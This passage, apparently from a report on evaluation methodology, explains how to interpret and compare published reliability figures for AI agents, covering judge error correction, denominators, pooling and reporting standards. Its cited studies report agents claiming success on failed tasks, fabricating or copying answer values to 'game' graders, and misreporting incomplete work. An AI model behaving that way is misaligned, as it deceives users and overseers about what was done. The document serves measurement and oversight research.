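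But their argument assumes that the judge treats every model's answers alike, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests with answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of that lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
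|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate human labels for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the result worse because, when both models have the same *c* and *f*, the false-alarm rate cancels and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by *c* − *f*. For any judge better than chance, this enlarges the gap and cannot correct its sign. For Qwen's answers, *c* − *f* was 0.38, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the published −33. For Gemma's answers, it was only 0.09, so the judge could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The last method was the only one to get the sign right, but it overstated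 the lead threefold.

Fiedler's result is more relevant to comparisons between agents. Advani found that confident wording misleads judges, and models differ in how confidently they write, so a judge's error rates probably differ between agents too. A reader should therefore correct an agent's figure only with error rates measured on that agent's runs. Error rates from another study are useful mainly for testing how sensitive a conclusion is to judge error.

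*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a full conversion takes. It estimated what share of webpages contains AI-generated or AI-edited text, using more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026. The detectors' false-alarm rates came from pages from before 2022, because hardly any of them can contain such text, and the catch rates came from labelled test sets. The false-alarm rates could vary with language, type of site and length of text, and the catch rates with language. One detector caught only 15.1% of AI text in languages other than English, so the researchers used it only on English pages. They then weighted each group by its number of pages and estimated a share of about 24% for August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

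Visokay and colleagues also used reweighting to compare groups of sites. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. When they gave both groups the same mix of languages, text lengths and site types, the shares were 11.1% and 26.7%, so the mix explains almost none of the gap.

### Bounds when some labels are unchecked

Many papers check too few labels to calculate a correction but enough to calculate a range. Advani had a person review 100 tau2-bench failures labelled as false successes and 100 labelled as honest failures. The reviewer confirmed 92 of the first group and 91 of the second. These percentages are precisions, the share of labels that were right. They can't be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula, which requires the share of real false successes that received the label. The review also left out the 361 ambiguous failures.

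A range for the 35.6% follows from the counts in three steps:

- If 92% of the 616 false-success labels are right, they contain about 567 real false successes.
- At most 9% of the 753 honest-failure labels, about 68, are really false successes.
- Between none and all of the 361 ambiguous failures are false successes.

The share of failures that are false successes is therefore between 33% (567 of 1,730) and 58% (996 of 1,730). This range doesn't include the review's sampling error. Moving each confirmation rate to the less favourable end of its 95% interval widens the range to about 30% to 62%. The 361 ambiguous messages account for 21 of the 25 points between 33% and 58%, so deciding how to classify them would narrow the range far more than a larger review of the clear labels.

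If every silent run on AppWorld failed, false successes were 48.8% of all failures there, which is inside the range for tau2-bench. So although the published figures are 35.6% and 75.8%, the converted figures don't establish on which benchmark agents presented a larger share of their failures as successes. However, false successes made up a much larger share of all runs on AppWorld (40.6%) than on tau2-bench (5.7% to 10.1%), and no plausible labelling error could account for that difference.

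### Pooling several studies

If several studies tested the same kind of detector, a reader may want one summary of its performance. Averaging the catch rates and the false-alarm rates separately can give a misleading answer. Suppose three studies tested the invented detector, one at each of its three thresholds:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 40% | 2.5% |
| Middle threshold | 70% | 10% |
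| Loose threshold | 90% | 30% |
| Separate averages | 67% | 14% |

At a false-alarm rate of 14%, this detector catches about 74% of false successes. The separate averages understate the performance of the detector that all three studies tested.

Medical researchers usually avoid this with a bivariate model, which Reitsma and colleagues adapted in 2005 for studies of diagnostic tests. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* describes its structure. The model converts each study's sensitivity (catch rate) and specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate) to log-odds, the logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). It assumes that the true pairs of values vary between studies, following a two-dimensional normal distribution with five parameters: two averages, two variances and a correlation. Averaging the three invented studies on the log-odds scale gives a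 catch rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, close to the detector's real performance at its middle threshold.

The correlation between catch rates and false alarm rates helps to explain why studies disagree. Studies with higher catch rates should also have more false alarms if the studies mainly used different thresholds, but fewer if some had easier cases or better systems. The variances measure how much results differ beyond chance, and the model can use them to predict where a new study's result is likely to fall.

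No meta-analysis of this kind from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover detectors of agent failures or AI-written text, so the nearest examples come from medicine. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* of dental lesions (2026) pooled seven studies of AI systems that read three-dimensional X-ray scans. The catch rate averaged 88.2% and specificity 85.1%. Studies with higher catch rates also tended to have higher specificity (a correlation of 0.62), so different thresholds don't explain most of the variation.

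The published variances imply that about 95% of comparable studies would have a true catch rate between 55% and 98%, and a false-alarm rate between 3% and 50%. The real ranges are wider, because this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the averages. A hospital that relied on the average catch rate of 88.2% could get a much lower rate in practice.

*Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* from radiology reports is closer to the study of agents, because the systems it covers read text. It found a pooled catch rate of 91% and a specificity of 96%, but estimated that practically all the variation between studies was not due to chance. Averages like these summarise a literature but poorly predict how any particular system will perform.

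### When conversion fails

No calculation can turn a rate for one event into a rate for another. For example, false successes and corrupt successes never overlap, and the rate of one doesn't determine the rate of the other. Converting a rate of overclaims about unopened files into a rate of false successes would require a study that recorded both events in the same runs.

Missing counts are a more common obstacle. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence models for imaging detection of hepatic steatosis*, a review of AI systems that detect fatty liver disease, found 29 studies but could pool only the 19 that gave enough counts. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection*, which combined earlier reviews, could pool only catch rates, because those reviews reported specificity inconsistently. Similarly, a reader can't recover a catch rate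 from a study of agent failures that publishes only an AUROC.

Reweighting also fails if behaviour within each type of case depends on the setting. On tau2-bench, false successes were 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail. No weighted average of those two figures could give the 3% found in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result.

Sethi and colleagues produced a similar change by adding one instruction to the deployment prompt. They told the model to begin each answer with a status line reading OK or FAILED, and to write FAILED whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% on the same requests and tool failures. An operator whose agent has such an instruction can't estimate the agent's rate by reweighting the 14.1%.

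The paper also proposes the status line as a detector of failed tool calls, because between 99.7% and 99.9% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the status line's false-alarm rate can't be measured. A model that always wrote FAILED, even when the call returned a valid balance, could have achieved the same result. Calculating the detector's precision in ordinary use would require a second test in which the tools work.

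## How to read a published reliability figure

Before converting or comparing a figure, a reader has to know what it counts, and abstracts seldom give enough detail. Six steps will usually find the answer elsewhere in the paper:

1. Restate the figure as a full sentence that names the event, unit, denominator and population.
2. Find the cases that the authors excluded and the cases that have no verdict.
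3. Find out who or what assigned the labels, and how the authors checked them.
4. For a detector, find the negative class, the prevalence in the test set and the threshold.
5. Recalculate the figure from the published counts, then try the other plausible denominators.
6. Decide which comparison the evidence allows.

*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) states the denominator and unit for each rate. Its integrity failure rates are out of 186 records, each covering one agent on one task. Its resolution rate is out of 236 assessments that went to further review, each covering one scoring dimension.

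The second step can reveal different rules within one study. *EnvOS* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks in which information changes while the agents work. Sometimes an agent never takes the action that triggers the change. The researchers count such a run as a failure in a workflow involving claims forms, but discard and replace it in one that involves booking a clinic session.

The third step requires more than a high agreement score. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a second labelling of 50 task pairs matched the original rule on every pair. But the relabeller was the same language-model agent that had run the original procedure, and it could see the rule's labels while relabelling. The paper discloses this, so readers can discount the perfect score.

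### Fourteen runs out of 97

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined five models' results on Agents' Last Exam, an automatically graded benchmark of long professional tasks. Each model attempted each of 108 tasks once. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 "gamed" 14.4% of its runs, based on 75 clean runs, 14 gamed runs and 8 that were not assessed.

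The figure means that in 14 of 97 runs, Sonnet's output contained a correct answer value that the agent had apparently copied or made up instead of computing. The researchers excluded the other 11 tasks for every model because they could not re-run those tasks' graders offline. Gaming can also occur in failed runs, and only 3 of the 14 gamed runs passed. The share of Sonnet's passes that were unearned is therefore a different figure, 3 of 15, or 20%. Its 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 45%, because there were so few passes.

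The 14.4% keeps the eight unassessed runs in the denominator. The paper gives all three percentages below for Gemini, and the last two columns for the other models are arithmetic on its counts:

| Model | Gamed | Not assessed | Share of all 97 runs | Share of assessed runs | Share if all unassessed runs were gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 12 | 10.3% | 11.8% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 | 14.4% | 15.7% | 22.7% |
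| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 28 | 25.8% | 36.2% | 54.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 7 | 39.2% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 3 | 50.5% | 52.1% | 53.6% |

The choice hardly matters for Sonnet, but Gemini could rank anywhere from third to last. The high end is unlikely because in most of the runs with missing verdicts, the agent had produced no answer values to trace, so it had none to fabricate. The published denominator therefore suits a question about all runs, while the 36.2% figure is more useful to someone who sees only runs that produced an answer.

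GPT-5.5, a language model that voted three times on each doubtful case, decided 11 of the 14 verdicts that a Sonnet run was gamed. Fixed rules decided the other three. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 14 by hand and upheld every one. This is good evidence of precision, but it can't reveal gamed runs that the method missed.

To estimate the method's catch rate, they planted correct values in runs it had cleared. The method flagged 36 of 38 runs (95%) in which the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 (4%) in which executed code wrote the value. Because it missed nearly all of the second kind, the 14.4% is best read as a minimum.

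### False completion claims in the same paper

Sediqin and colleagues also count false completion claims, and report 55 for Sonnet without a percentage. In a false completion claim, the agent's closing message claims success, but re-running the grader reproduces a failure. This is close to a false success, except that anything short of a full pass counts as a failure. A claim is "hard" if there is evidence of a concrete defect, such as a missing file, and "soft" otherwise.

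The paper's breakdown of re-graded results gives the missing denominators. For Sonnet, 79 runs failed re-grading, 15 passed and 3 remained undecided. The benchmark had given partial credit to 34 of the 79 failures. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and assume that every confirmed false claim came from a run that failed re-grading, as the paper's definition requires.

| Model | False claims | Share of 97 runs | Share of failures | Hard claims only, share of failures |
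|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 56.7% | 69.6% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 41.2% | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 36.1% | 42.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 27.8% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The ranking of the five models depends on whether the event is defined to include soft false claims. Sonnet has by far the most false claims overall, but more than half are soft, and it drops to third when only hard claims count. Dividing by failures instead of runs doesn't change the ranking, because all five models failed about equally often (79 to 85 times).

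Neither denominator shows how often a success claim was false. The paper doesn't give the number of success claims, but its other counts are enough to calculate a minimum share. Only Sonnet's 15 passing runs and 3 undecided runs could contain a true success claim. If the 55 false claims include every success claim in a failed run, Sonnet claimed success in at most 73 runs, and at least 75% of those claims were false. The same calculation gives at least 49% for Opus. These shares are high largely because the tasks are hard, so they would be a poor guide to easier work.

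A closing message counted as claiming success if it matched certain word patterns. Two annotators agreed on 48 of a sample of 50 Sonnet messages, and the patterns had an F1 score of 0.91 against their consensus. So a moderate number of labels may be wrong, but far too few to explain the gap between Sonnet's 55 claims and Opus's 17.

The paper changes the denominator for its second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. It reports false claims there as a share of failures, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7%. A reader who divided the model's 40 false claims on the first benchmark by 97 runs would see a rise of about 22 percentage points between the benchmarks. With failures as the denominator for both, the rise is 13 points.

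### Four grades of claim

The sixth step has four possible outcomes, each of which supports a different kind of sentence:

| Grade | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Same quantity, same cases | On the same 97 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 49 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gamed 14. |
| Same quantity, different cases | GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 50.5% of its runs on Agents' Last Exam and 6.1% on Terminal-Bench, where the tasks and agent software were different. |
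| Convertible quantities | If every silent AppWorld run failed, agents there presented 49% of their failures as successes, which is within the range of 25% to 63% for five newer models on Terminal-Bench. |
| No valid comparison | Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete file reviews, and Sediqin and colleagues found gamed answers in 14.4% of Sonnet's runs; neither rate can be calculated from the other. |

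A comparison on the same cases can still be wrong by chance. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet five times on each task in two separate campaigns and counted the tasks whose result changed between pass, partial and fail. The result changed on 22 of 87 tasks (25.3%) in one campaign and on 23 of 50 (46.0%) in the other, which used a subset of the same tasks. The paper's comparison of models uses the 46.0%, which is 2.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.0%. With the 25.3%, the ratio would be 1.4. The paper reports both campaigns, but a reader who saw only the comparison table would think Sonnet's instability much better established than it is.

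The second example sentence mentions the tasks and software because they may explain the whole difference. Terminal-Bench tests the final state of a computer system, so there are few answer values for a model to copy or invent. The drop from 50.5% to 6.1% therefore isn't evidence that the model behaves more honestly on the command line.

The third sentence depends on its opening condition. The published AppWorld figure left out runs without a status, which raised it to 75.8%, above the whole Terminal-Bench range. A writer who reports a converted figure should always state the assumption behind it.

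*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, in effect puts every exact value it cites in the fourth grade. It does not rank scores across papers, because their denominators differ, and it reports each value with the set of opportunities in which the event could have occurred. This is a sensible default, but it is stricter than necessary when authors publish enough counts to convert between denominators. Some totals have no usable denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, collects publicly disclosed agent failures, and its counts depend on who chooses to publish, so they can't show how often agents fail.

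A reliability figure can be independently verified and still describe only one firm's agent, so good evidence for a figure doesn't make it comparable with others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes three levels of evidence for a claim about a deployed agent: the firm asserts it, the firm tests it in its own environment, or an independent assessor tests it. A separate label marks results that are comparable across institutions because they come from common reference conditions.

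### One detector, four pieces of advice

The four positions on comparison can disagree about a single detector. Suppose a team wants to monitor an agent in which 7% of success claims are false. It is considering Advani's trained classifier and an invented rival from another study:

| | Advani's classifier | Invented rival |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Prevalence in the test set | 7% | 30% |
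| Catch rate at a 20% flag rate | 89% | 64% |

Advani's classifier and its rival have nearly the same AUROC, but Advani's has a catch rate 25 points higher at a fixed flag rate. Someone who accepts only comparisons between systems tested together would not rank them. Converting the figures to the team's own prevalence favours the rival, at least if reviewers have little time.

When 30% of runs are false successes, flagging 20% of runs can catch at most 67% of them, so the rival's 64% is close to the ceiling. The figures imply a precision of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. If 7% of runs were false successes, the same threshold would flag 5.5% of runs and still catch 64% of the false successes. Interpolating between Advani's published results at flag rates of 5% and 10% gives a catch rate of about 53% when 5.5% of runs are flagged.

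If the team can read 20% of runs, Advani's classifier becomes the better choice. It catches 89% of false successes at that rate, while the rival would catch about 70%. The rival's figure is an estimate based on its AUROC of 0.82, which means its ROC curve can rise only slightly above a straight line from its known operating point to the point where it flags every run. The choice between the detectors therefore depends on review capacity and prevalence, not AUROC.

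Both calculations assume that the team's runs resemble the test cases. That assumption is weak if the team's agent works in a new domain, since the AUROC of Advani's classifier fell to 0.67 in an unfamiliar one. In that case, the team should run both detectors on its own labelled runs, as the third position recommends. At a prevalence of 7%, it would need to label about 1,400 randomly chosen runs to find 100 false successes. A team that can't label that many has to rely on the conversion and should treat the detectors as equal if the predicted lead is small.

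### What authors should publish

Most of the detective work would be unnecessary if papers included four things:

- For agents, the five counts that allow any change of denominator, from false successes to unclaimed successes, separately for each system.
- The number of excluded and unjudged cases for each system, with the reasons.
- Who or what assigned the labels, whether the people checking them could see the original labels, and a table showing where they agreed and disagreed.
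- For detectors, the number of positive and negative cases flagged at several thresholds, along with the size of each class.

Studies that compare two agents should also report each agent's rate, not just the gap between them, as *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) recommends in its analysis of web-agent evaluations. The paper advises separating failures supported by evidence from runs whose outcome is unresolved. Combining them makes an agent whose runs were poorly recorded seem to fail more often than the evidence shows.

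Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 (47%) report no chance-corrected statistic for label agreement. Three language models also coded the papers, and the four sets of codes agreed well on this point, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

The six steps also apply to the 47% (26 of 55 papers). Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the figure doesn't estimate the share across the whole field. Five of the 55 papers rated nothing and had no agreement to report. If all five are among the 26, the share among the others is 21 of 50, or 42%. The 26 also include benchmarks that have no second rater because they grade with a fixed rule, such as comparing a database with its expected state. Caban points out that such a rule can be perfectly consistent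 and still wrong. For example, a check for the word "Paris" would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital of France. Authors who use fixed rules should therefore compare a sample of the verdicts with human judgements.

Caban also reports, more broadly, that about 80% of the papers use an unsuitable or incomplete agreement measure, or none, but this finding is less certain. The four raters' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and their alpha was 0.549, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends even for exploratory work.

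A chance-corrected statistic isn't enough by itself, because it depends on prevalence. Sediqin and colleagues had annotators classify 40 of GPT-5.6 Sol's false claims as hard or soft. They agreed on 36, or 90%, but nearly all the claims were hard, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

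which gives (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.29. For Sonnet, whose claims were more evenly divided, kappa was 0.84. A reader who saw only the two kappas would conclude that the GPT labels were much worse. The full table of agreements and disagreements prevents this mistake.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from a single party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A second organisation would therefore often report a different figure from the one published.

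Medicine has a more established answer in STARD-AI, a minimum set of reporting criteria for studies of AI diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) developed it with many stakeholders and describe it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Authors who follow its checklist state the test's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. Studies of agent failures could adopt this item unchanged, because the intended use determines which denominator and threshold matter.

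Guidance on AI evaluation is newer and is mostly written for people who run tests. The US standards agency NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026. One of its three parts covers how to analyze and report results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In another NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models, which can show how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions.

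*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model and check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

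Another NIST draft, from August 2026, may make comparison harder. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a method for designing their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. A customised test can match an organisation's use much better than a public benchmark. But if each organisation defines its own events and cases, its results will be comparable with others' only if it also publishes the counts.
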